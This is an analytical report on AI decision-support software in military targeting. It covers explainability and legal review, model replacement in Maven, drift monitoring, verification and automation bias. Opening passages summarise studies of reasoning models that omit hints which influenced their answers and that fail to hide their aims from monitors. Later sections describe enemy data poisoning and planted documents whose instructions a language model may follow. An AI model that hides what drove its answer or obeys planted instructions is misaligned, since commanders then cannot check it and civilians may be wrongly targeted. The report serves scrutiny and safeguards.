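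Later models write out long reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent, so a staff officer who read either model's reasoning in those cases would usually have missed the hint's influence.

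In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X. Some models systematically answered "yes" to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. This happened for 13 per cent of question pairs with GPT-4o mini, but for only 0.04 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet therefore did very well in this test but badly in the one with planted hints, probably because the tests measure different things, since a model can answer consistently and still not mention a hint that influenced it.

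Evidence also suggests that written reasoning becomes more informative as tasks get harder. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models struggled to hide their aims when a task was too complex to do without writing out the steps. By this logic, written reasoning should be more trustworthy for working out whether a convoy could have reached a bridge by dawn than for recognising a tank, which a model can do without written steps.

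All these models are well out of date, so their percentages do not apply to the software armies use now, but the method still applies. Testers could note in an intelligence file that the colonel believes the vehicle is a tank, then check whether the system's answer changes and whether its written reasons mention the colonel.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also try to examine the network itself. It consists of many small units called neurons, each computing one number from the numbers it receives. On the standard view, neurons mix unrelated concepts, so nobody can give a single neuron one clear meaning. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, cites a more pessimistic view, that networks are so unlike human thinking that no amount of technical knowledge would let people understand them.

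Findings from late 2026 suggest this is too pessimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most individual neurons are understandable, and estimated that about 90 per cent of those in one open language model have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

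This is still far from an explanation a commander could use. Researchers might establish that one neuron in the village classifier responds to long, thin objects and another to snow. But a single label can depend on thousands of neurons, so someone would still have to work out which ones mattered for this vehicle and how they combined. Cammarata's estimate also comes from a language model and may not hold for an image classifier. Even from a complete account, the analyst would learn only that the classifier had responded to a long, thin object, and would still have to find out whether it was a gun. The findings could help engineers sooner. If engineers discover that snow raises the score for "tank", reviewers can add snow to the list of known failures they give the commander.

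### The case for relying on proven performance

Nothing in the law of armed conflict expressly prohibits opaque software. Liivoja (2025) notes in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* that the law does not require any specific level of technical understanding either. A soldier may fire a rifle without knowing the physics of a bullet's flight. Commanders also trust experienced analysts who cannot say exactly how they recognise a camouflaged gun.

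Wood, a philosopher, argues that people who use a military system need to predict when it will work and when it will fail, but seldom need to know its reasons. He compares AI with a combat dog. A handler cannot know what the dog is thinking but has learned from long practice when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist could explain the dog's behaviour but might predict it less well. Wood thinks explanations mainly help engineers design systems and trace faults. In combat, a complete explanation would take too long to read, and a shorter one may leave out what mattered. He also fears that armies will treat explainability as a "check box" and neglect training.

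Wood's example of what goes wrong is Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner that the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down in 1988 after the ship's crew mistook it for a fighter, killing all 290 people aboard. He attributes the disaster to overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad cooperation between units, none of which an explanation of the software would have fixed.

The experiment with clinicians supports Wood's doubts about explanations, but his alternative depends on conditions that headquarters software may not meet. A handler works with the same dog for years, but the Pentagon wants to put new commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to learn how they behave. In an interview with the University of Amsterdam (2026), the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska also warned that updated AI systems usually cannot be adequately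 tested. Wood further assumes that armies act in good faith and set their software to avoid wrongly flagging civilians, even if it then misses more targets. But the officers who described Lavender said that staff lowered the threshold when they ran short of targets.

### What a commander needs in order to verify

Sullivan argues that commanders can hardly verify a target if they do not know what information led to the recommendation or how the software weighed it. He sees a greater problem with proportionality, because if software has already balanced civilian harm against military advantage in some unknown way, the commander may lose control of a judgement that the law leaves to people. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, want developers to treat explainability and auditability as design requirements from the start. They consider a model "ill-suited" to military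 decisions if nobody can question its reasoning.

Defenders of proven performance can reply that the law requires commanders to verify the target, not the software. In the village, staff can send a second drone, see the drill at the end of the boom and cancel the strike without knowing why the classifier made its mistake.

This reply works for the rig because people can see what the rig is. It works much less well for someone whom software has flagged from phone records and movements, because a second drone would show only a man walking down a street. If the officer cannot learn that the flag rests on a shared chat group and two changes of phone, they cannot ask whether the man had ordinary reasons for either. The officer then cannot resolve the doubt about his status, and Article 50 requires them to treat him as a civilian. The need for an explanation therefore depends largely on whether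 staff have some other way to check the target.

In such a case the officer needs the underlying evidence, much as staff would ask an informant what he saw. How the software weighed each item matters less, provided that testers have measured its error rate in similar conditions. Having the evidence also reduces the problem of unfaithful reasoning. If a language model cites a real intercept that shows the man giving orders to fighters, the intercept is evidence about him whatever led the model to its answer. But engineers trying to find out why the software keeps flagging the wrong people need reasons that reflect how it works.

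A list of evidence can also mislead by leaving things out. Most flags will look convincing if the software shows only the evidence for them, so the display should also include evidence against them, such as a hospital work pass.

### Minimum levels and sliding scales

Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, take a position between these two. They argue that commanders can comply with the law only if they can foresee an attack's effects, and that a state arguably could not lawfully use a fully opaque system. They don't expect commanders to trace an algorithm in the field, but commanders should have a reasonable understanding of how the system will behave in the situation at hand, mostly from earlier testing. They cite a US Patriot air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its developers had not looked hard enough for weaknesses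 during design, so its operators did not know of them. The article mainly concerns physical weapons and sets aside purely digital decision support. Its argument applies fairly well to decision support too, since commanders also need to foresee how a recommendation may be wrong, although a person can still reject it.

The Asser Institute (2024), summarizing later work by Kwik and Van Engers, explains that improving explainability can reduce accuracy because a model simple enough to read may have less predictive power. In *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), Kwik and Van Engers conclude that the law sets minimums for both performance and explainability, and they would give priority to performance once a system meets both.

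This is a sensible rule if performance includes the people who check the output. In the earlier example of 10,000 people or objects, an opaque classifier produced 495 wrong flags. Suppose a readable one wrongly flags 8 per cent of the same 9,900 non-targets, or 792. On software accuracy alone, the opaque classifier is better. But if analysts catch 20 per cent of its errors and 60 per cent of the readable classifier's, 396 wrong flags remain with the opaque classifier and about 317 with the readable one. The readable classifier leaves fewer wrong flags only if analysts catch more than half of its errors, and they also have more flags to check. The experiments on explanations give no reason to assume that analysts would catch that many, so an army would have to test each classifier together with its analysts.

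The ICRC puts more weight on independent evidence. It wants users to be able to check an output against another source and disregard the output where appropriate, and it considers a single output unlikely to be enough for a legal assessment. Liivoja argues that people cannot fulfil the duty of constant care unless they understand what a system can and cannot do, but his argument does not go as far as requiring reasons for each output.

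A natural extension of these views is to ask for more explanation when testing is weaker or the stakes are higher. If testers have measured a classifier's errors on the road and in the season where it will be used, and it only tells analysts where to look, staff can use it even if it gives no reasons. If the unit moves to a city in winter, they should at least be able to see which features led the software to flag each object. Before an attack on a person in a family home, they should have the full evidence, however well the software has performed.

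Under a sliding scale, armies may treat explanations as a substitute for tests. A heat map does not give staff an error rate for snow, and the mapping method may itself be less reliable on snowy images. Armies should therefore run independent checks even when they have explanations. Staff also need to be wary of explanations that mainly serve to win their trust. Klonowska (2026), in *Techno-legal tinkering in war*, drew on interviews with military practitioners and examined how armies use confidence scores to increase users' trust in AI. Armies can use explanations for the same purpose. Kwik and Van Engers accept that explanations are meant to persuade, but insist that they must also be accurate.

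### What NATO, the United Kingdom and the United States have promised

States have also made promises about understanding AI that go beyond the written law. None of these principles is legally binding in itself.

| | Name of the principle | What people should understand | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, 2021 | Explainability and traceability | AI applications | Review methods, sources and procedures, including verification and validation |
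| United Kingdom, 2022 | Understanding | AI systems and their outputs | Mechanisms that developers build into the design |
| United States, 2020 | Traceable | The technology, its development and how to operate it | Auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation |

NATO uses the word "explainability" but calls for applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", which good documentation might satisfy without reasons for any particular flag. The British principle is the only one of the three that expressly mentions outputs, so it gives the strongest support to an analyst who wants to know why the software flagged a particular vehicle. The American principle concerns the technology and its development and operation. An army could meet it with thorough records and well-trained staff even if nobody could tell how the classifier reached its results. All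 three qualify the required understanding with "appropriate" or "appropriately", and none specifies how much is enough.

Sullivan thinks governments have been moving away from explainability. NATO's revised strategy of 2024 reaffirmed the earlier principles but set no goals for explainable AI. The 2023 political declaration promises auditable methods, data and documentation, but in Sullivan's view these cover what goes into a model and not the model itself. The declaration also calls for user training.

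The status of the American principle is now uncertain. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy with a section on "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'". The section calls for models without ideological "tuning" or usage limits that might restrict lawful military use, and orders officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. It does not mention the 2020 principles or expressly withdraw them. Defense One (2026) described responsible AI as one of the "blockers" that the strategy sets out to remove. The strategy's own list of blockers omits responsible AI but includes testing, evaluation and certification where these slow experiments and fielding.

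That matters to both sides of the legal dispute, because an army that relies on proven performance needs the tests even more than one that relies on explanations. The memo calls for "interpretable results" from one of its seven lead projects, the one on deterrence, but not from the project on AI agents for decision support, which runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". It also creates a board that can waive non-statutory requirements, which could include any based on the 2020 principles.

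## Systems that keep changing while in use

A test report, a calibration table and a heat map all describe the software as it was when they were made. If someone later changes the software, or it starts to receive different information, the staff may be relying on evidence that no longer applies, often with nothing on the screen to show this.

### Ways a system can change

Continued learning, also called online learning, can work through users' corrections. If an analyst changes a vehicle's label from "tank" to "tractor", the training procedure slightly adjusts the parameters so that the same image would get a lower score for "tank" next time. The classifier uses the same parameters for every image, so the correction also shifts its scores for other vehicles, mostly by tiny amounts. After thousands of corrections, it may label many images differently, although nobody has released a new version.

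In scheduled retraining, engineers collect new images, train a new version away from the operation and install it on a date they choose. The system does not change between updates, so testers can examine a fixed version.

Software can also give new answers while its parameters stay the same. Many systems built on language models search a store of documents for reports that seem relevant to an officer's question, then add them to the text the model receives. If a clerk files a report that puts an armoured unit near the village, the model may describe a vehicle as a probable tank when it called the same vehicle unidentified the day before. Some systems also save notes from earlier conversations and feed them into later ones, so two officers may get different answers to the same question.

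The supplier can also replace the whole model. The maps, menus and buttons may look the same afterwards, but the new model was trained on different data and makes different mistakes.

Staff can also change a system's behaviour by rewriting the standing instructions sent to a language model with every question, or by moving a threshold, as the officers who described Lavender said their colleagues did. An army that logs new versions but not these settings will miss some of the most important changes.

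### Documented changes and foreseen ones

The best-documented change in a military system is the replacement of the language model in Maven. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* cites two people familiar with Maven, who said that it used prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's model, Claude. One of them said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software to replace Claude.

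Accounts differ on when Maven moved from Claude to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". In early October, several people told the BBC that the military had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that the model was embedded in Maven. Both accounts could be partly right if some parts of the platform changed earlier than others. Unless the screen named the model, an officer who read a summary in July may not have known which one had written it.

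Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar was judging his own company's product, and his claim is hard to reconcile with Michael's remarks. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, and that each model had different attributes depending on the mission. Models that differ this noticeably probably make different errors too. Sankar added that users who build applications choose the model themselves, so two applications in one headquarters may run on different models on the same day.

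More model replacements will follow, because the US Department of War stated in its January 2026 strategy that US forces should not work with models that are "months or years old" and that developers should release updates faster than the enemy can adapt.

Reference information has also failed in a documented case, though the problem there was that nobody had updated it. On 28 February 2026 US missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed 123 children, according to Bloomberg's account of an internal Pentagon investigation. The site had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* explains that an analyst had noted changes at the site as early as 2019, but in a system that was not connected to that database.

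Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, another summary of Bloomberg's report. Palantir said identifying such deficiencies was not its responsibility, and Bloomberg reported no evidence that Palantir's software was at fault. Palantir has since built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target, which also changes the system. Officers who last used Maven in the spring may not know about these tools, and others who have only heard about them may expect them to catch every outdated record.

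*Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a Pentagon toolkit on responsible AI, calls for project teams to retrain models often enough to keep them relevant and to make sure that new data does not degrade them. It is unclear how closely teams still follow this guidance under the 2026 strategy.

Continued learning during operations is still mostly a future possibility. Lawyers have discussed it for years, chiefly for autonomous weapons, but no well-documented public case exists of decision-support software changing its own parameters in combat. Some systems may already do so, since armies keep such details secret.

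### Errors that learning can introduce

When software learns from new data, it can lose abilities it already had, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the village classifier, which wrongly flags 3 per cent of civilian vehicles in summer and 23 per cent in snow, trains on thousands of winter images. Each adjustment reduces its errors on those images, but nothing in the procedure protects what it learned from the summer ones. Its false positive rate might fall to 8 per cent in snow but rise to 12 per cent in summer. Staff who monitor it only in winter will see an improvement, and the higher summer error rate will not show until April. Engineers can limit this by mixing old images into the new training data, if they have kept them.

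An enemy can also plant data. Suppose the enemy sends ordinary lorries with a blue stripe past the drones for several weeks. Analysts correctly label each one as civilian, and the software learns to treat the stripe as a sign of a civilian vehicle. The enemy then paints the same stripe on lorries that carry missiles. A search for mislabelled images would not reveal this, because every label was right. A document store is easier to corrupt, since a single false report can change an answer immediately, without any training. A planted document can even contain instructions that a language model may follow as if they came from the user.

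Software may also learn from operators' approvals as if each one confirmed that an earlier output was right. In the example of 10,000 people or objects, the system produced 90 correct flags and 495 wrong ones. If analysts approve all the correct flags and catch 60 per cent of the wrong ones, they still approve 198 wrong flags. If every approved flag is then used as an example of a target, 198 of the 288 new examples, or 69 per cent, will train the software to flag people or objects that are not targets. Even if the analysts caught 90 per cent of the wrong flags, more than a third of the new examples would be wrong.

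The same approvals make the software look better than it is. An army that counts approved flags as correct would record a success rate of 49 per cent (288 of 585), when the true figure is 15 per cent. Analysts who see the higher figure may trust the software more and approve more flags, which would raise the recorded rate again even though the software had not improved. The army also cannot learn from the approvals about the ten targets the system missed, because nobody reviewed what it did not flag.

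To break this loop, an army needs labels from a source other than the software or the person who accepted its output, such as a patrol that later inspected the vehicle. A strike does not automatically supply such a label. If an army records every man it kills as a fighter unless someone proves otherwise, the strike will appear to confirm the software's flag whether or not he was one.

Engineers know all three problems from civilian machine learning. The same problems are foreseen in military decision support, but there is no well-documented public example of any of them there. The problem with approvals needs the most attention because an army can cause it simply by training the system on the most convenient data it has, without any enemy action or change of season. Scheduled retraining can cause it as easily as continued learning.

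### Old tests, old habits and lost outputs

The range of 3.8 to 6.5 per cent for the village classifier's false positive rate applies only to the version tested in March. An update may leave the rate unchanged, but the staff cannot know this until someone tests the new version.

Retraining can change a system's confidence scores even if every label stays the same. The vehicle that scored 84 per cent had raw numbers of 4 for "tank", 2 for "tractor" and 1 for "lorry". If retraining makes all three numbers one and a half times as large, the same vehicle scores 94 per cent. An officer who looks only at flags above 90 per cent will now see this vehicle and others like it, although the evidence about them is no stronger than before.

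Users' experience also goes out of date, and experienced users may be misled most. Suppose the old version wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 civilian vehicles, 40 of them drilling rigs. The analysts have learned to watch for rigs, so they catch 36 of those 40 and two of the other ten, which leaves 12 errors. A new version makes only 40 errors, but ten involve rigs and 30 involve harvesters. With the same habits, the analysts catch nine of the rigs and six of the harvesters, which leaves 25. Although the new version makes fewer errors, about twice as many get past the analysts until they learn its new weakness. Wood's comparison with a combat dog therefore holds only while the system stays the same.

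Changes to a system also make its outputs harder to explain. An analyst who doubts yesterday's flag may want to run the image again with the tube covered. If the software has changed overnight, the result shows what influences today's version, which may not be what influenced yesterday's. A language model could give a different answer on the second day because of a new version, a new document or the usual randomness, and the officer can't tell which from the text.

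To reproduce an output, staff need the version of the software that produced it, the exact input, the documents and settings in use at the time, and a record of any random choices. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) suggests that design standards could require software to log every input and output, much like an airliner's flight recorder. Such a log would show staff and any later investigator what the software produced. To find out why, they would also need a copy of the old version, which a commercial supplier may already have withdrawn.

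### A drift from 5 to 8 per cent

Suppose the false positive rate in the example of 10,000 rises from 5 to 8 per cent, while the system still finds 90 of the 100 lawful targets.

| | At 5 per cent | At 8 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 90 | 90 |
| Wrong flags | 495 | 792 |
| All flags | 585 | 882 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15% | 10% |

Each flag looks the same as before, with the same kind of box and perhaps the same score, but the total has risen by half. Staff could easily conclude that more of the enemy have arrived. If the false positive rate had stayed at 5 per cent, an increase from 100 to about 450 lawful targets would have produced the same total.

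To tell whether the rate has risen, the staff need a random sample of people or objects that they know are not targets, including ones the system did not flag. A common design accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and aims for an 80 per cent chance of catching a real change. The number of non-targets required is then approximately

((1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) ÷ 0.03)²

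which comes to about 380. The values 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent, and 0.03 is the difference between the two rates. Among 380 non-targets, the staff should expect 19 flags if the rate is still 5 per cent and about 30 if it has risen to 8. They would treat more than about 26 as evidence of drift.

Units in combat rarely get that many independently checked cases. A unit that confirms ten vehicles a week as civilian would need about nine months, and by then the season, the enemy's behaviour and perhaps the software would have changed again. A larger increase, such as from 5 to 20 per cent, would usually show up in fewer than 30 checks. Monitoring can therefore catch a sudden failure quickly but may miss a gradual one for months.

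Most staff check only the flags. They would need to check about 270 to detect the fall from 15 to 10 per cent in the share of flags that are correct. But that share also falls when there are fewer targets in the area, so staff cannot tell from this check alone that the software has got worse.

When the cause lies in the software, engineers can use a method that takes less work. They can run the March version and the current one on the same images and look at the cases where the two versions disagree, without knowing the correct labels. If the current version flags 300 objects that the old one did not, analysts can examine those first. But if local farmers have bought a new kind of harvester that looks like a tank, both versions will make the same mistake, so the comparison will not reveal it.

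### The case for learning

The new harvester also illustrates a reason to let software learn, since a frozen classifier will keep flagging it for as long as farmers use it. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) warns that training data can quickly lose its value once a conflict begins, because each side tries to act in ways the other does not expect. It accepts that a model may then need retraining.

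Kwik compares the situation to email, where spam filters keep adapting because spammers keep changing their methods. He acknowledges that freezing a model makes it easier to test and predict, but less able to cope with an opponent who adapts. The Russian crews who covered their tanks with sheet metal only had to make them look different from the pictures on which engineers had trained the Ukrainian software.

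Outdated software can endanger civilians as well as soldiers. If a classifier that used to find 90 per cent of tanks now finds only 40 per cent, staff may lower the detection threshold to find more of them, which will also flag many more civilian vehicles. Retraining the classifier on images of local tractors could sharply reduce these errors. An army that had a retrained version tested and ready but kept using the old one would find it hard to show that it had taken every feasible precaution.

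This is a strong argument for updating software, but a much weaker one for letting it update itself. A classifier learns to recognise a covered tank only if someone supplies the right label, and usually a person has to find out what was under the metal first, which takes far longer than the computing. Software that adapts within minutes, before anyone has checked the facts, has little to learn from except its own outputs and the approvals of busy analysts. Speed may matter more for equipment such as radio jammers, where the system can measure directly whether a signal got through, but a headquarters that selects targets seldom gets such clear feedback.

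### Weighing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to forbid learning during operations, which Kwik lists among the safeguards that others have proposed. Testers, analysts and lawyers then all deal with the same version. But the war can still change and the store of documents can still grow, so the false positive rate can drift from 5 to 8 per cent even if the system's parameters stay fixed.

An army keeps most of the advantages of learning if it also retrains its software regularly and releases each new version only after testing it. Running a classifier on a thousand images takes little time, but collecting images from the new conditions and establishing what they show is slow. Testers should also rerun the old cases, such as summer fields and drilling rigs, to check for forgetting. Each test needs some new images as well, because if testers use the same ones for every update, engineers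 will gradually favour versions that happen to do well on them.

A developer can instead let the software learn within limits. Limiting how far each parameter may move offers little assurance, because a tiny change can flip a label that was already close to the decision boundary, while a larger one may have no visible effect. Limiting the outputs is better. For example, the developer can automatically test each change on a fixed set of images and reject it if the software flags too many civilian vehicles. The developer has to compare each new version with the one that reviewers approved, because if each change may add half a percentage point to the previous version's false positive rate, six changes can raise it from 5 to 8 per cent.

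Some limits on what the software can change may apply in only one direction. For example, it might be allowed to add buildings to the list of protected sites but not to remove them. This protects civilians if the software wrongly concludes that a site is no longer protected, but an enemy could exploit it by training the software to classify an ammunition store as a clinic, so a person would still have to review the additions.

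The last remedy is to monitor the system and keep an earlier version ready. The Pentagon toolkit calls for procedures to switch off or roll back a system that behaves in unintended ways. Rolling back helps after a bad update, but much less if the world has changed, because the old version may be even more out of date. A fallback can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to its quality, as Claude did in Maven. Michael called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on a single model. Having several models reduces that risk, provided testers have tested each one on the task it would take over.

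Monitoring also depends on people telling each other what they see. Kwik imagines drones that mistake civilians for fighters when a local clothing pattern is viewed from a certain angle. Several platoons have such incidents, and each commander could dismiss one as an accident. If the commanders shared their reports, they could notice within the month that the errors involved the local population, even if nobody could yet identify the pattern and the angle. Under this approach, which Kwik calls iterative assessment, an army keeps revising its view of a system as evidence arrives from its use. He notes that military doctrine already calls for learning from past operations, but that after-action reviews often lack resources and focus on whether the attack achieved its purpose, with little attention to civilians.

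For software that helps to select targets, the best approach is to freeze the version used in operations, retrain often, test each new version before release and keep a shared record of errors. This slows updates somewhat, but in most headquarters the delay would be short compared with the time it takes to find out what the new images show. Continued learning is easier to justify where a mistake does not affect an attack and the correct answer soon becomes known, as when software predicts how much fuel a convoy will use.

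### When a change calls for a new legal review

Article 36 requires review up to a weapon's adoption and does not mention later changes. States have partly filled this gap. According to Kwik, the United Kingdom reviews a system again when its use or capability changes, and Australia does so when it adapts or modifies a weapon. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires a new senior review if changes to the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures make a variant substantially different from what officials approved before. It is unclear how far this requirement, like the directive's testing rules, applies to software at a headquarters.

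None of these rules specifies how much change is enough. In an article for defence companies, a barrister at Pump Court Chambers describes the threshold as an open question. The article is partly an advertisement for early legal advice, but its suggestion that developers keep logs showing exactly what changed between releases is useful and practical.

If a system keeps learning while in use, a strict reading would invalidate its review as soon as one parameter changed. Kwik considers this concern overstated, since changing individual parameters does not fundamentally change what the software does. But thousands of small changes can add up, even if no single change is an obvious reason to stop and review the system again.

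A workable test is whether the system still does what the reviewers approved, in the conditions they considered and within the error rates they accepted. If a retrained classifier passes the same tests with similar results, including for each season and each group of people, the army needs a new test record but probably no new legal review. Switching to a different language model should normally require both, as should using unchanged software for a new purpose, such as when staff who used the classifier to decide where to look start using it to rank targets for attack. Adding a report to the document store requires only the ordinary check on where the report came from.

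Article 36 reviews are meant to find legal problems before use, so a review comes too late if staff have already acted on something new the software has learned. If an army allows continued learning, the reviewers therefore have to approve a range of possible changes in advance, and the software has to stay within that range until the next review. It may be impossible to guarantee this for a complex system in a changing war, which is another reason to freeze targeting software between reviews.

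Kwik adds a situation that most of these rules miss. In his second invented case, officers under pressure consult a language model about possible targets. The urgent tone of their questions leads the model to favour speed over accuracy, so it misidentifies civilians as targets. The tests had not revealed this tendency. When the errors came to light, people learned something new about the system, but neither the software nor its surroundings had changed. Belgium's rule comes closest to covering the case, because it requires another evaluation when relevant new information becomes available after a review.

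Kwik would treat every legal review as provisional and reopen it when evidence from use justifies doing so. He thinks withdrawing approval would be a reasonable response in the case of the language model. For the drones, reviewers might prohibit their use only in regions where people wear the patterned clothing. He recommends treating reviews this way but acknowledges that existing law probably does not require it. It would also burden smaller armies, which may lack the staff to collect and analyse the data. But continuing to rely on an approval after learning that part of its basis was wrong would be difficult to reconcile with the duty of constant care.

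### What the ICRC proposes for weapons and for decision support

The ICRC wants a binding international ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. It considers a weapon unpredictable if its design, or the circumstances or manner of its use, prevent a human user from understanding, predicting and explaining how it functions and what effects it has. The ICRC is concerned, among other things, that machine learning may change how a weapon functions after an attack has begun. A user who cannot predict a weapon's effects cannot reliably direct it at a particular military objective, and in the ICRC's view such a weapon is indiscriminate by nature.

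Its preliminary recommendations for decision-support systems constrain design and use but do not include a similar general ban on unpredictable systems. They draw on the 2024 expert consultation with the Geneva Academy. Outputs should be predictable and reliable enough to support the user's decision. Developers should retest a system when its intended use changes, when a modification alters its function or effects, or when it performs worse than expected in a conflict. States should update the legal review after such a modification or a new use. Armed forces should restrict each system to the tasks and contexts for which it has been tested and reviewed. They should also have a way to suspend it when a problem appears, until it has been modified, retested and reviewed.

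The recommendations exclude some uses altogether. AI decision support should never be part of the command and control of nuclear weapons, and its recommendations must not feed directly into weapons that target people without further human intervention.

Lighter rules for decision-support software than for autonomous weapons make sense because a person can still reject what the software proposes. When the false positive rate drifts from 5 to 8 per cent, the system produces 297 more wrong flags, each of which an autonomous weapon could turn into an attack. Analysts who catch 60 per cent of wrong flags would let through about 119 of these, and analysts who catch 20 per cent would let through about 238. The lighter rules are therefore justified only to the extent that people really check. If officers have a few seconds for each name, an unpredictable decision-support system poses much the same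 danger as the weapons the ICRC wants to ban, and an army should apply similar limits to how the system can change.

The ban and the recommendations are not binding law, but an army can adopt the rules on retesting and suspension without waiting for a treaty.

### What a commander should ask about changes

Before relying on an output, a commander should find out which version of the software produced it, and when and in what conditions testers last examined that version. The staff should be able to say what has changed since that test, including the model, the documents it draws on, its standing instructions and its thresholds. If the system learns during use, they need to know what it learns from and who can stop it. They should also ask which errors the latest update introduced, because suppliers usually announce only the improvements.

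Suppose the staff in the village answer that the image classifier has not changed since its test in March, but that last Tuesday the supplier replaced the language model that summarises its results. Nobody has yet tested the new model on local reports. The commander can still use the March error rate for the classifier's flags, as long as the season and terrain match the test. Until someone tests the new model, the staff should read the classifier's output and the original reports, and treat the summary with caution because they do not know what errors the model tends to make.

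If nobody can say which version is running or what has changed, the commander has no test record to rely on. The software may have improved since March, but the staff have no evidence of that, so they would have to verify a target it flagged as if an unknown caller had reported it.

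## Verifying the output and deciding whether to attack

A test record shows the staff how often flags are wrong, but they still have to find out which ones. In the example of 10,000 people or objects, the system flags 585, of which 90 are lawful targets and 495 are not. Wolf describes two ways a person can catch the wrong flags and calls the share caught the detection rate.

### Two kinds of check

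In a plausibility check, an analyst looks at some of the data the software used and judges whether the result looks right. The analyst might see in the drone image that the "gun" is jointed in the middle, or notice that a phone record belongs to a different man with the same name. Wolf thinks a military operation is unlikely to leave enough time for anyone to retrace how the software combined many weak signs. The check therefore depends largely on judgement, or even gut feeling, and works better when analysts are rested, well trained and familiar with the software. Its main weakness is that the analyst and the software rely on the same data. If the image is too blurred to show the joint, both can make the same mistake.

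The other kind of check uses evidence the software did not have, such as a view from a second drone or a report from a patrol. This evidence has to help distinguish targets from the people or objects the software tends to confuse with them. Wolf gives the example of Lavender, for which officers reported only one check, whether the marked person was a man. This check used new evidence, but it could not reveal that a man marked as a fighter was a police officer.

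Suppose a plausibility check removes 70 per cent of the wrong flags and a check against an independent source removes 95 per cent. Each check also rejects nine of the 90 real targets.

| | No check | Plausibility check | Independent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 90 | 81 | 81 |
| Wrong flags | 495 | about 149 | about 25 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 15% | 35% | 77% |
| Time per flag | none | 20 seconds | 30 minutes |
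| Time for all 585 | none | 3.25 hours | about 290 hours |

The detection rates are invented, and 70 per cent is generous for a 20-second check. Even at that rate, almost two thirds of the flags that pass the quick check are wrong. Checking every flag against the independent source works far better, but it would take ten analysts nearly four eight-hour shifts, and almost a quarter of the remaining flags would still be wrong.

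The staff can save time by doing the quick check first and using the independent source only for the 230 or so flags that remain. The whole process then takes about 118 hours. If the two checks miss different cases, about 73 correct flags and seven wrong ones pass both, so 91 per cent of the flags that pass are correct. If the quick check catches only errors that the independent source would also have caught, 25 wrong flags pass and 75 per cent are correct.

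These numbers help to decide whether the slower check is feasible. Wolf argues that the benefit of an extra check depends on how many wrong flags the earlier steps have left, and that its drawbacks include the analysts' time it takes and the real targets it rejects. Here the second step takes about 115 hours and removes at least 124 wrong flags, which is less than an hour of an analyst's time for each. That is little time to spend to avoid attacking a civilian, unless the delay itself endangers people.

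Using software to pick people out of records requires separate checks both that the named person is an enemy fighter and that he is the person now in the sights. Wolf points out that existing targeting procedures usually require only one of these steps. Soldiers either recognise a stranger as an enemy fighter or recognise a particular person whom they have orders to attack.

### Automation bias in decisions about force

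All these calculations assume that analysts reject wrong flags. Dorsey (2025) notes in *Proportionality under Pressure* that people often treat errors in decision-support software as less serious than errors in autonomous weapons because they expect a person to correct the software. Automation bias makes it risky to rely on that correction.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how far people defer to advice they cannot check. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which it had carried. After a robot agreed or disagreed, they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes,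 but they did not know that its advice was random.

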